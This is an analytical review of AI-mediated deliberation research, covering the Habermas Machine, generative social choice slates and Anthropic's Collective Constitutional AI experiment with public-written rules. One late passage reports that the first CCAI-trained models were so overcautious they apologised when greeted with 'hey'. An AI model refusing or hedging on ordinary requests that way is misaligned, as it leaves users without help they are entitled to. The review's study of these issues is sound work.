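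This control group rules out mere exposure to opinions, but at least three other explanations remain. Participants may have found good reasons in the statement, they may have gone along with what looked like the group's view, or the model's fluent writing may have persuaded them of something their group did not particularly believe. The researchers found no significant relationship between the direction a statement leaned and the direction its group moved. But they did not control how far the statements leaned, and the lean depended on the opinions in each group.

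A better experiment would assign the lean at random. For each group, the system could produce two sets of statements with equal predicted popularity, one leaning each way, and show participants only one set. If their final opinions followed the lean of the set they saw, the system would be producing the agreement. If their final opinions were much the same either way, it would be closer to finding a position the group was already disposed to reach. Another control would show some participants a statement based on a different group's opinions about the same question. If their opinions changed just as much, their own group's views would have had little to do with the change. Participants gave their final ratings immediately after the session, so a second survey some weeks later could show whether the changes last.

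Groups can also converge without an AI mediator writing a statement for them. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared three ways of preparing people for a group discussion, one of which used AI to help them reflect. In all three conditions, the most extreme opinions in each group moved closer together during discussion, and they moved about 50% more after AI-guided reflection than in the weakest condition. The average direction of opinion change did not differ between conditions, which the paper interprets as a sign that the AI was not steering people. An average could hide steering in opposite directions in different groups, but comparing several versions of the process is the right way to check for steering.

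### How much the minority counts

To measure whose views ended up in the statements, Tessler and colleagues converted every text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then placed each text on a line between a plain "yes" and a plain "no" to the question, and calculated how much weight the majority's and minority's opinions needed to reproduce the group statement's position.

On average, 29% of a group was in the minority, and the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36, probably because the first statements leaned towards the majority, so people in the minority had more to object to and the revisions took account of their objections.

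This is good evidence that the system does not simply write down the majority's view. It is weaker evidence that the system protects any particular minority because, as Chooi and colleagues point out, the result is an average. An average weight of 0.36 is compatible with the minority having no weight in some groups. The measure also captures only how far a statement leans towards yes or no, so a statement could lean by the right amount and still leave out the minority's main reason.

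Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, even though the statements gave extra weight to the minority. The majority side grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority side in 20–26%. A person who starts in the minority is therefore more likely to lose allies in such a process than to gain them.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online platform for paid research. For a further test, the team recruited 200 people through the Sortition Foundation, which selects members of citizens' assemblies by lot. This sample matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The participants met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Every group discussed the same nine issues, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction.

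| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts is weaker than for the first two. Opinion on Brexit did not change, and opposition to universal free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

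On asylum and national pride, a minority position became a majority one. An official polling these 200 people would have reported one collective position before the sessions and a different one afterwards. Supporters of deliberation would trust the later answer because people had thought about it. However, the sessions left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally includes, so participants had little new information beyond what other people had written.

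The groups had no contact with one another, but the same AI system mediated all of them, so any shift they shared could come from reasons common among the British public or from a slant in the model. The shifts do not fit a simple political slant, since encouraging national pride is usually a cause of the right and the other four are more popular on the left. Tessler and colleagues again checked whether groups moved in the direction their statements leaned, and found no significant effect. But their estimate was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so the data are consistent with anything from a slightly negative effect to one of about 0.25. An effect near the top of that range could explain a good part of the shifts. Running the same nine questions with human mediators, or with a model from another company, would be a much stronger test.

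### Agreement as the goal

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Nicolás Palomo Hernández of the Scuola Normale Superiore in Florence argues that the design rests on a narrow idea of democracy. He says the system treats agreement as the purpose of deliberation and has no way to end a discussion by finding that the parties' positions are irreconcilable. In his reading, Habermas thought that people must be open to agreement to argue in good faith and that any result must remain open to challenge, but never that deliberation has to end in agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection by Volpe, who thinks that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it.

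This criticism is right about the scoring, which rewards drafts that people will endorse, but it overstates the limits on what the system can write. The 2026 paper from Tessler and colleagues suggests that a useful statement might report that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Participants could all endorse such a statement. The more serious difficulty is that nothing in particular would make the system choose it over a vague compromise that the same people like slightly more.

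Palomo Hernández also objects that people take part alone. Each person writes two short texts and evaluates some statements, and nobody has to defend a view against someone who rejects it. When participants change their minds, he argues, they are responding to a machine's prediction of what they will find acceptable. The experiment in which people read one another's opinions somewhat supports this, because those people did not change their views. But participants in the main experiments were also responding to reasons that other members had written, which the system had combined into a single text.

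His third complaint concerns the questions. DeepMind had a language model generate 10,000 of them from 175 examples written by its researchers, who then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. One example asked whether horoscopes are good for people to read, and Palomo Hernández notes that the list could have included the regulation of large technology companies. This is a fair point about the experiments, since participants had no control over the agenda. As he acknowledges, though, it does not apply to the mediator itself, which would work equally well on questions participants had chosen.

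He also criticizes the system for adding up preferences in a utilitarian way. That describes the 2022 version, and the Schulze method replaced it.

### What a private process leaves out

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, makes a different objection in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He accepts the statistics but doubts that the process counts as deliberation, which he sees as a way for people to build trust, empathy and respect. He asks readers to imagine citizens in isolated pods who make policy by interacting only with the machine. He thinks friction between people is valuable because emotional reactions and open disagreement reveal what others care about.

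The 2024 experiments did not measure any of this. They measured whether participants moved closer on the minimum wage, but not whether they thought better of those who disagreed with them. Sætra argues that without such measurements, nobody can tell whether the system promotes democratic engagement or only "the illusion of consensus".

He also worries that people may defer to statements because they come from a machine and seem neutral. This would be easy to test by showing different groups the same statements, telling some groups that a person wrote them and others that an AI system did.

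In 2026 Tessler and colleagues conceded that digital mediation loses some of the trust and empathy that grow in face-to-face talks. They think it is an open question whether a group needs these to write a good proposal or to carry it out. They also see advantages in privacy, since people may be more honest when nobody can judge them. In the original surveys, participants mostly felt they had influenced the result, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is reassuring about how the process felt, but it does not show how participants regarded one another, which was Sætra's question.

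The missing relationships matter more for a public that has to act together than for a group that only has to produce a text. People who have compromised with one another in person have some reason to expect the others to keep the bargain, but participants who have only ranked statements in private know little more than that the others ranked them too.

### Fairness and scale

The 2026 paper treats fairness as a separate problem at each stage of the system. At the counting stage, designers can choose a rule that gives minorities more weight. At the prediction stage, the model should be equally accurate for everyone, which is hard to guarantee. Language models may predict less well for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views, and an inaccurate prediction is like a miscounted ballot. The paper proposes letting people see and correct the predictions about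 them, and having the system ask for clarification when it is unsure.

The 2024 system avoided exact duplicates among its 16 drafts but had no other mechanism for making them varied. If none of the drafts expresses an unusual compromise, neither the simulated election nor the real one can choose it. A group can adopt several statements instead of one, which would reduce the pressure to fit everyone's views into a single text. Researchers have developed rules for choosing such a set.

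The experiments used groups of no more than five people, and Tessler and colleagues warn that optimizing for endorsement in a much larger group could produce short, bland statements. People would also find it hard to check a statement that drew on a thousand opinions, so errors could go unnoticed.

They suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would split into 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would look for common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every layer, which is an advantage over a single summary of a thousand comments.

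But layers also carry risks. If a majority were enough at every stage, a proposal could win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of 1,000 residents. Random seating makes this extremely improbable, but someone who chose the seating could arrange it, which would be a form of agenda control.

A small minority's view could be lost in a more ordinary way. Suppose one resident in ten holds some view. With random seating, about 35 of the 100 tables would have nobody who held it, and most of the others would have only one or two people who did. The system might reasonably leave the view out at each table, and the next layer would then have no record that 100 people shared it. Sending a tally of omitted objections up with the statements would help.

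The 2026 paper also acknowledges that the system assumes people write what they really think. Participants in an experiment have little reason to do otherwise, but a campaign group with money at stake might work out which opinions and critiques shift the statements most. The paper calls for researchers to test this by deliberately attacking the system. It leaves open who should train and run such a system, and how it would protect the sensitive opinions that people submit.

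### Use since the experiments

Tessler and colleagues present the system's statements as proposals for people to revise, approve or reject. They do not think it should produce binding policy by itself. Their suggested uses include university governance, neighbourhood associations, party platforms and, more speculatively, negotiations over international agreements. A human facilitator could also edit the system's drafts before showing them to a group.

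Any of these would need additional safeguards. A sample fact sheet in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants and is suitable only for people who are already informed. It also calls for human oversight of the process. The original researchers acknowledge that the system cannot check facts and that ill-informed opinions may lead to ill-informed statements.

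When Palomo Hernández published his critique in 2025, DeepMind had not released the tool to the public, and only its own team had tested it. Later researchers have borrowed its ideas or analysed its voting rule, but none of the work described here independently repeats the main experiments with human participants. *Habermolt* (2026) builds on this line of work by having AI delegates take part for people, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion still take participants' time.

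DeepMind has published its questions and the participants' responses, so outsiders could recount the rankings under other rules. But those data don't show how people would have ranked the drafts that the simulated election discarded, because nobody saw those drafts.

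## Generative social choice: a slate of statements instead of one

A statement that has to suit five thousand people, rather than five, may say very little. One way round this is to use several statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a procedure that reads people's free-text opinions and writes a short list of statements, called a slate, in which each statement represents an equal share of the people.

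Classical voting theory starts from a fixed list of options, as do Arrow's theorem and List and Pettit's. A collection of written opinions doesn't come with such a list, so somebody has to write the options first, and a good option that nobody thought of cannot win. Fish and colleagues give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could not choose a middle course, though more of them might have been happy with one.

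A language model can write new options and guess what people would think of them, but voting theorists want proofs, and nobody can prove much about a language model. The paper therefore first assumes that the model answers certain questions perfectly, and proves what a procedure built on those answers would guarantee. It then measures how close a real model comes to those perfect answers. If models improve, the proofs stay the same and only the measurements need repeating.

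### Two queries and a loop

The procedure uses two kinds of query to the model. In a discriminative query, the model estimates how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement. In a generative query, the model is given a group of people and a number r, and has to write the statement that makes the r-th most satisfied person as satisfied as possible. With 100 people, setting r to 100 produces a lowest common denominator, since the statement has to please the least satisfied person, while setting r to 1 produces somebody's ideal statement, which the other 99 may hate.

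To represent 100 people with five statements, the procedure sets r to 20:

1. It asks for the statement with the highest possible 20th-best rating and adds it to the slate.
2. It finds the 20 people who would rate that statement highest. The statement now represents them, and they leave the pool.
3. It repeats both steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20.

The last statement has to suit everyone who is left over, whether or not they have anything in common.

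### What a minority of 20 is owed

Suppose the town asks 100 residents what to do with its market square. Eighty want to keep the parking and 20 want to close the square to cars. On a scale from 0 to 6, everyone rates any statement of their own view 5 and any statement of the other view 0.

If the town picks the five most popular statements, all five are versions of "keep the parking", and a fifth of the residents have no statement on the list that represents them. This happens because each of those five has 80 supporters, while no statement for closing the square has more than 20.

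Fish and colleagues rule this out with a standard they call balanced justified representation. It requires a way of matching people to statements, with the same number of people (give or take one) for each statement, that leaves no large group with a shared complaint. With n people and k statements, a group has a complaint if it contains at least n/k people and there is some possible statement that all of them would rate at or above a certain level, but each of them is matched to a statement they rate below that level. Here n/k is 20, so there are just enough residents who want to close the square to have a complaint.

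| Slate | Most people who can get a statement they rate 5 | Meets the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Five for parking | 80 | No, the 20 who want closure have a complaint |
| Four for parking, one for closure | 100 | Yes |
| Three for parking, two for closure | 80 | No, 20 who want parking have a complaint |
| One for parking, four for closure | 40 | No, 60 who want parking have a complaint |

Only the four-to-one slate passes. The equal matching rules out the last row. Without it, all 80 supporters of parking could share one statement, and a slate that gave four-fifths of its space to a fifth of the town would count as representative. The Chamberlin–Courant rule, applied earlier to the Polis votes, has this weakness and would score the second and fourth slates equally.

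### Why the guarantee holds

If the model answers both queries perfectly, the procedure always meets the standard. Take any 20 people who would all rate some statement at least 5, and consider the round in which the first of them leaves the pool. All 20 are in the pool when that round starts, so some statement has a 20th-best rating of at least 5. The generative query finds the statement with the highest 20th-best rating, so the 20 people who leave with it all rate it 5 or more. At least one of them belongs to the group and has no complaint, so the group has none.

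This promise is weak because one satisfied member is enough to fulfill it for a group of 20. Up to 19 of the people who would give a statement 5 can end up with something they like less, so at least 41 people in a bloc of 60 are content, but possibly only one in a bloc of exactly 20. In the market square example this doesn't matter, because the only way to satisfy even one of the 20 is to put closure on the slate. But suppose one of them would also give 5 to a statement about delivery vans that another group likes. She could leave the pool with that group, and the other 19 would have no guarantee.

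A minority of 19 is not guaranteed a statement to begin with. The cut-off depends only on the number of statements, so asking for four instead of five would raise it from 20 to 25.

The guarantee can fail if the model makes errors. Suppose that, in answering the discriminative query, the model wrongly predicts that five of the 20 support parking. Only 15 people then seem to want closure, so no statement for closure has a good 20th-best rating in the early rounds. The five could leave the pool with the majority, and the statement chosen in the last round would have to suit 15 opponents of parking and five supporters. All 20 would end up with statements they rate below 5, even though the procedure had followed its rules.

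For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the slate. The town would adopt the slate only if none of those statements gave a large enough group a complaint. This check doesn't depend on the model's predictions, so it answers part of the circularity objection, but it doesn't cover statements that participants might have preferred and didn't write.

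### How well the model answers

The researchers tested the discriminative query on 100 US residents' views about abortion. Each person answered several questions in their own words, summed up their position, and rated how well five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). OpenAI's GPT-4o was given everything except one rating, which it had to predict. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. It correctly ordered two people's ratings, or one person's ratings of two statements, 86.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Most mistakes involved ratings one step apart.

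That is good for a divisive subject, but the model was given a lot of information, including each person's ratings of the other four statements and their reasons. A council with a box of one-line comments would have much less. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a critique of language models in democratic discussion, argues from its own evidence that the models are weak at predicting people's preferences about new statements, especially on contested subjects, where the method would be most valuable. The two findings may be compatible, since the models may not have had the same amount of information.

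The generative query is harder to implement and to test. GPT-4o could write a decent statement for a group of like-minded people but was bad at finding such a group. Putting everyone's opinions in one prompt to an older model tended to produce bland statements. The researchers therefore use clustering to find people with similar views, have the model write a statement for each cluster, and use the discriminative query to choose among the drafts. Nobody knows how far the chosen statement is from the best possible one.

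The model's instructions for writing these statements are to leave out anything on which the group fundamentally disagrees, unless some wording would suit everybody, and to write as a single imaginary person. So each statement on the slate is a small-scale consensus statement, like those the Habermas Machine writes, and may leave out differences within a group of 20.

### Two pilots

The first pilot, in November 2023, was part of OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI grant programme. Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents, balanced by age, gender and race, how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. GPT-4 produced five statements from their answers. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 of them to each statement, choosing the matches that gave the highest ratings overall. Seventy-five per cent said their statement captured their opinion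 "perfectly" and another 18% said "mostly".

The 93% total is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any sensible slate might have scored well. Four of the five statements stressed privacy, and the other said that chatbots should avoid giving false information. Few people would object to either. Some of the seven dissatisfied people held views that the slate left out, such as that the benefits of using all the available data outweigh the privacy risks.

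The second pilot used the abortion survey and was a much harder test. The researchers balanced both samples by gender and 2020 presidential vote, and compared their slate with one that GPT-4o wrote in a single step from the same survey answers.

The procedure's slate had three statements in favour of broadly legal abortion, one that would make it illegal in most cases, and one that opposed its use as birth control but would allow it after rape or incest or to save the mother's life. This matches the opinions it was based on fairly well. When the researchers sorted the first 100 people by their favourite example statement, about 60 preferred one of the two that supported broadly legal abortion, 17 wanted to restrict it to certain circumstances and 15 wanted it to be illegal. The other eight wanted it to be legal in the first trimester and restricted afterwards, but they were too few to be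 guaranteed a statement and the slate didn't include one for them.

GPT-4o's own slate looked more balanced but under-represented the largest group. It had two statements for broadly legal abortion, two for making it illegal with few or no exceptions, and one for a time limit.

The fresh sample preferred the procedure's slate. According to a figure Lazar and Manuali quote from the paper, 84% said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". At every point on the scale, at least as many people gave their statement that rating or higher with the procedure's slate as with GPT-4o's. The researchers also looked for groups with a complaint by checking each slate against the other's statements. The largest group they found had five people for the procedure's slate and nine for GPT-4o's, and a group would need 20 to break the standard.

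This is the best evidence for the method, because real people rated both slates on a subject that divides them. But it is one comparison on one question, and the check covered only a few rival statements. The 100 people whose opinions produced the slate never saw it, so nobody knows how they would have rated it.

### Word budgets and inexact answers

A slate of five statements can be repetitive, as the three similar ones on abortion show, and it leaves out any group smaller than a fifth. In a sequel to the first paper, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) limit the total number of words instead of the number of statements. Each person in effect gets an equal share of the words, and people with similar views pool their shares to add a statement to the slate.

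If 100 people share 160 words equally, each person's share is 1.6 words. The eight people who wanted a time limit on abortion could together use 12 words, enough for "Abortion should be legal in the first trimester and restricted after that." The 60 who wanted abortion to be broadly legal could have one statement of up to 96 words instead of three similar ones. Every group gets space in proportion to its size, although a very small group's share may be too short to say much.

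The sequel also calculates how much the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. Suppose that predicted ratings are off by at most one point, and that the generative query always finds a statement with at least 80% as many supporters as the best one would have. A group then needs 25 people instead of 20 to be guaranteed a statement that takes up a fifth of the words, and its members may get statements up to two points worse than the one they could have had. The one-point error counts twice because the model can underrate the statement a group wanted and overrate the one it got. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can avoid this doubling.

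The bound depends on the largest error, not the average. GPT-4o's average error in the abortion survey was 0.93, so some of its errors were presumably larger. If the largest were three points, the guarantee would allow a shortfall of six, the whole scale, and would therefore be empty. In simulations with artificial opinions and random errors, the procedure did much better than the worst case, so the formal guarantee probably understates how well it works. But a model's real errors may not be random, and if it consistently misreads one group, that group bears most of the loss.

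PROSE, the working version of the new procedure, needs only a piece of text from each person and a word limit. Boehmer and colleagues ran it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 participants in a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared it with four simpler methods, such as asking GPT-4o for a proportional slate in one step. PROSE's average ratings on the four datasets ranged from 3.39 to 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the other methods' from 2.54 to 3.28. Two of the 16 differences were small enough to be due to chance.

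The ratings all came from GPT-4o rather than from the reviewers and residents, through a second set of queries that used longer reasoning. Boehmer and colleagues wanted this judge to be independent of the one inside PROSE, and they report a relatively low correlation between the two sets of predictions. But if both sets predicted people's opinions well, they would agree with each other, so at least one must be inaccurate. The results therefore show much less than the abortion pilot about whether people would feel represented.

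### Larger publics

A generative query has to include something about every person still in the pool, and a model can read only so much text at once. Querying it about a few people at a time doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose each query can cover only 16 of 100 people. For every set of 16 there might be a statement that those people love and nobody else does, and the model might return such a statement every time. Five such statements would please at most 80 people, even if one statement existed that all 100 would love.

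Real opinions are presumably more orderly than that. Fish and colleagues prove that if agreement follows reasonably simple patterns, the model can work from a random sample with only a small chance of failure. The sample's size doesn't depend on the size of the public, so the same procedure could serve a town or a country. However, the sample size in the proof grows with the fourth power of the number of statements, which is 625 for five statements, so the theorem may require thousands of people. Smaller samples might work in practice.

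Time and computation are another limit. PROSE took between 31 and 65 minutes and read up to 25 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to represent at most 80 people. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes that an approach built on generative queries can represent people proportionally but needs too many calls to a language model to scale.

### A disagreement in five statements

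The abortion slate contains one statement that abortion should be legal and another that it should be illegal in most cases. A group agent must keep its positions consistent, so it could not hold both. The slate makes sense as a report that about three-fifths of the public hold one view and the rest hold others. That report is consistent, but it describes the public's opinions and takes no position on abortion, so in Pettit's terms the procedure acts as a pollster rather than a spokesperson.

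In the example of the town's road repair, if people like an exact statement of their own view best, the 40% who favour the repair will get two of the five statements, and each of the three blocs of objectors will get one. This slate summarises the town's views very well, but it leaves the discursive dilemma unresolved, so the town still hasn't decided whether to do the repair.

The slate even omits some points of agreement. Eighty residents could accept "repair the roads as soon as the weather and the budget allow", but the procedure leaves it out because it selects statements that 20 people love over one that 80 would sign. Fish and colleagues intend this. In one of their examples, two people can each have a statement that suits only them, or they can share two statements that both like slightly less. The standard requires the separate statements, which Fish and colleagues think represent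 people better. The shared ones would be more useful to an official who has to find something most people will accept.

Those who see the contradictions as a merit have good reasons. Revel and Pénigaud think modern publics are irreconcilably plural, and they want tools that show people's disagreements as well as their common ground, so that people can reconsider their views in light of others'. A slate does this without requiring anyone to move towards the majority, which answers Palomo Hernández's complaint that AI mediators treat agreement as the purpose of deliberation. The circularity objection is also weaker here, because the slate describes opinions people already hold, and a survey of people who had no part in writing it can show if it is wrong.

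Like a slate of statements, a parliament elected by proportional representation reproduces the public's disagreements, but it then debates and votes until it has a law. Generative social choice ends with the slate. Boehmer and colleagues say their work is at most intended to inform decisions, not to automate them, so somebody else still has to decide what the town will do.

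## Alignment Assemblies and Collective Constitutional AI: public rules for AI systems

Sometimes the organization that collects people's opinions is also the one that acts on them. In 2023 about a thousand Americans voted on rules for a chatbot, and the AI company Anthropic trained a version of its Claude model on the rules that did best.

The Collective Constitutional AI experiment was one of the Alignment Assemblies, a series of public consultations that the Collective Intelligence Project began in February 2023. The Project wants the public to have a say in how companies and governments develop AI. ("Alignment" is the field's word for getting AI systems to act as people want.) *Alignment Assemblies* (2023), the Project's review of the first nine months, lists four things to settle before an assembly starts: the change the organizers want, the people to convene, the question and the tools.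 The organizers tried to tie each assembly to a decision that a company or government was going to make.

### The assemblies and what followed

A web page with the same title, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, sets out the plans for 2023.

| Partner | Question | Planned use of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summit for Democracy, a White House event | What generative AI will do to democracy | None stated |
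| OpenAI | Which risks of language models the US public wants to measure and reduce | Model evaluations, release criteria, standards and regulation |
| Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | How government policy should respond to generative AI | An event for developing ideas, then policy over the next year |
| Anthropic | Which principles the public wants AI to follow | Training a model |
| Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences | How it should respond when developers train AI on works under its licences | The organization's own response |

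The OpenAI assembly shows how weakly an assembly could be connected to a decision. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans what they most wanted to ensure as companies try to make AI safe. They answered on AllOurIdeas, a website that shows people two statements at a time and asks which they prefer. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that the Project's staff wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote 44, including all of the top five. The top-ranked statement was that people should fully understand AI systems and avoid relying on them too much. The lowest-ranked was that regulations should be removed. The Project concluded that people want regulation, and that they care more about good governance than about any particular risk.

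The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Paired comparisons show which of two statements people prefer, so a risk that worries everybody can still rank low if the alternatives worry them more. Moderators also deleted statements that nobody at the company could act on, such as "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." Participants could therefore choose between more regulation and less, but could not vote to stop AI development.

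OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant attending a discussion with six of the participants and replying to the report. In its reply, OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation and described work already under way, but it adopted none of the six recommendations outright. The Project conceded in its nine-month review that most such processes, including its own, are advisory and "create little accountability".

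OpenAI also launched a grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, in May 2023. It funded ten outside teams, including the one behind the first generative social choice pilot. OODA Loop, a trade news site, reported that OpenAI then formed a Collective Alignment team to build the public's ideas into its products.

The Recursive Public, another project of that year, applied the vTaiwan process to AI policy. According to Lazar and Manuali, participants proposed and voted on topics in Polis, a language model summarized and grouped their arguments, and a tool called Talk to the City placed similar arguments near one another on a map. This produced a list of priorities for AI policy. The organizers then repeated the process on one priority to write guidelines for it. Because participants chose the subject before discussing it, they had more control of the agenda than participants in the OpenAI assembly.

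Lazar and Manuali say some critics might dismiss such projects as "democracy-washing" because technology companies paid for many of them. They set aside the question of motive, which seems right, since a company's motives are hard to establish. It is easier to check whether the results changed anything, and Collective Constitutional AI is the best case for this because Anthropic documented it so fully.

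### A thousand Americans and 275 statements

Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a chatbot with a list of written principles called a constitution. For each prompt in a large collection, a grader model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. Another model learns from these choices to score responses, and the chatbot learns to write responses that score well. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution that Claude used at the time, drawing partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

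For the public version, a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. It could not match them by race because its tools did not track race (Huang, Siddarth et al., *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The researchers admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months, because unscreened participants in trial runs had submitted confused or off-topic statements. They assumed that this would not distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screening questions required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the sample included only people who were already following the subject.

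Participants used a modified version of Polis that required them to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the conversation, because people in the trial runs had not known what to write without examples. They based seven of these on Anthropic's constitution.

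Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that these seed statements made a material difference, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. The published lists suggest a somewhat larger effect. At least nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the final constitution in nearly the same words, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's principles. One of them, "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", is identical to a principle in Anthropic's list. But participants voted for all nine and would probably have thought of several themselves. The seeds gave the public's list some of Anthropic's wording, but they cannot account for most of the list.

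The Project alone moderated the statements and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything that seemed irrelevant or technically impossible. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot had no way to do so. Whether an AI should inform on its users is still a question of values, and a practical one for systems that can send messages, so what counted as irrelevant depended on the product Anthropic had in 2023.

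### From votes to training

Polis sorted the participants into two groups and gave each statement a consensus score, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the public's highest-scoring statements until those also contained 95. This set the cut-off at a score of 0.723.

With two groups, a score of 0.723 means about 85% agreement in each. A rule that 80% of both groups supported would fail with a score of 0.64, which was also the average score of all the statements. The cut-off therefore excluded rules that large majorities of both groups wanted. Huang and colleagues chose it because they thought training was more likely to work on a list like Anthropic's constitution, and they acknowledge that no "true" threshold existed. If Anthropic's constitution had contained half as many ideas, the public's would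 also have been shorter, even with the same votes.

This was one of ten decisions that the researchers made between the votes and the finished model.

| Decision | What they chose | Effect on the content |
|---|---|---|
| Valid data | Dropped participants and comments they judged invalid | Slight, by Anthropic's account |
| Score | Polis's consensus score | Kept out rules that either group disliked |
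| Cut-off | 95 ideas, to match Anthropic's list | Large: excluded many popular rules |
| Duplicates | Removed them | Changed the emphasis |
| Similar ideas | Combined them | Changed the meaning of some |
| Wording | "Choose the response that…" | Turned bans into comparisons |
| Weights | All principles equal, with no order of priority | Left conflicts to the model |
| Prompts | Reused Anthropic's collection | Probably left some principles with little effect |
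| Balance | Reduced the weight of training data about harmlessness | Changed the model, not the list |
| Everything else | Anthropic's model, helpfulness data and settings | Determined the behaviour that no principle covered |

Removing duplicate public statements affected the comparison with Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues reduced ten overlapping statements about objectivity to four, and thirteen about accuracy and honesty to eight. Their reason was fair, since people often repeat an idea only because Polis hasn't shown them that somebody else has submitted it. But Anthropic's constitution kept its own repetitions. It uses the word "harmless" six times and has four similar principles about offending people from non-Western or less industrialized societies. The comparison therefore kept the emphasis that repetition gave to the company's principles but reduced it for the public's.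 In *Collective Constitutional AI*, its account of the project, Anthropic accepts that keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better, and it isn't sure that it chose correctly.

Combining statements sometimes changed their meaning. "AI should only be used as a tool for good" is a rule for the people who use AI, but the researchers merged it with two others into a principle about which response is "most oriented towards the good". Similarly, a participant who wrote that AI should be accessible for people with disabilities may have been thinking of screen readers or speech, which a choice between two pieces of text can't provide.

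The standard wording weakened nearly every prohibition. One seed statement was that the AI should never provide information unless it was very confident. The final principle favours the response that is less likely to provide information without that confidence, so if both responses are guesses, training still rewards the better one.

No one checked the list of principles as a whole, either. One principle favours responses that go along with the user's questions "without filter", and another favours the least toxic response. The two conflict when a user asks for an insulting joke, though they are not contradictory in List and Pettit's sense. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model and that settling them would need much more human input. In Pettit's account, a group becomes an agent by checking and revising its own commitments, and no member of the public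 had a chance to do that here.

Anthropic calls its reuse of the old prompts for training "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts. The team noticed this too late. The first models were also so overcautious that they answered "hey" by apologizing for their previous responses. The team reduced the weight of the harmlessness data until people found the models less annoying.

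### The public's principles and Anthropic's

The public constitution has 75 principles and Anthropic's has 58. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints them together and estimates that about half of the concepts overlap. Both include principles against cruelty, discrimination and invasions of privacy.

The public cared more than Anthropic about objectivity, and several of its principles favor balanced information and put facts before opinion. It also wanted responses to be accessible to people with disabilities. More than half of its principles describe qualities to encourage, such as friendliness and creativity, while Anthropic's focus on what to avoid. Only Anthropic's list includes principles against appearing to be a medical authority and for choosing the response that would be least objectionable if shared with children.

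The largest difference in subject matter concerns the AI itself. The last fifteen of Anthropic's principles are about its desires, power and identity, or the danger it poses to humanity. The public's list has about four on these themes, including one that favours the response with "the least jealousy towards humans". The public may worry less about these themes, or the difference may reflect the invitation to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", which does not obviously call for views on human extinction.

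The final list left out most of the disputed questions. The researchers had marked eight of their seed statements as potentially controversial, including ones about free speech, historical injustice and support for democracy. None of the eight recognizably appears in the list, although a participant's principle about conspiracy theories comes close to one of them. Two of the seeds took opposite sides on whether the AI should put the common good before individual liberty, and both were excluded because the groups didn't agree enough on them. Huang and colleagues take the high agreement on most statements as a sign that public participation might "transcend partisan divides". The agreement was real, but the list would show little disagreement in any case, because the rule selected statements that the groups agreed on.

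Some of what remained is also so general that few people would vote against it. Under different principles in the public constitution, the grader is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", the most "worthwhile" one or the most "acceptable" one.

### How the models differed

Anthropic trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same, including the random seed. Both models were the size of Claude Instant, a small commercial model.

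| Test | Public's list | Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

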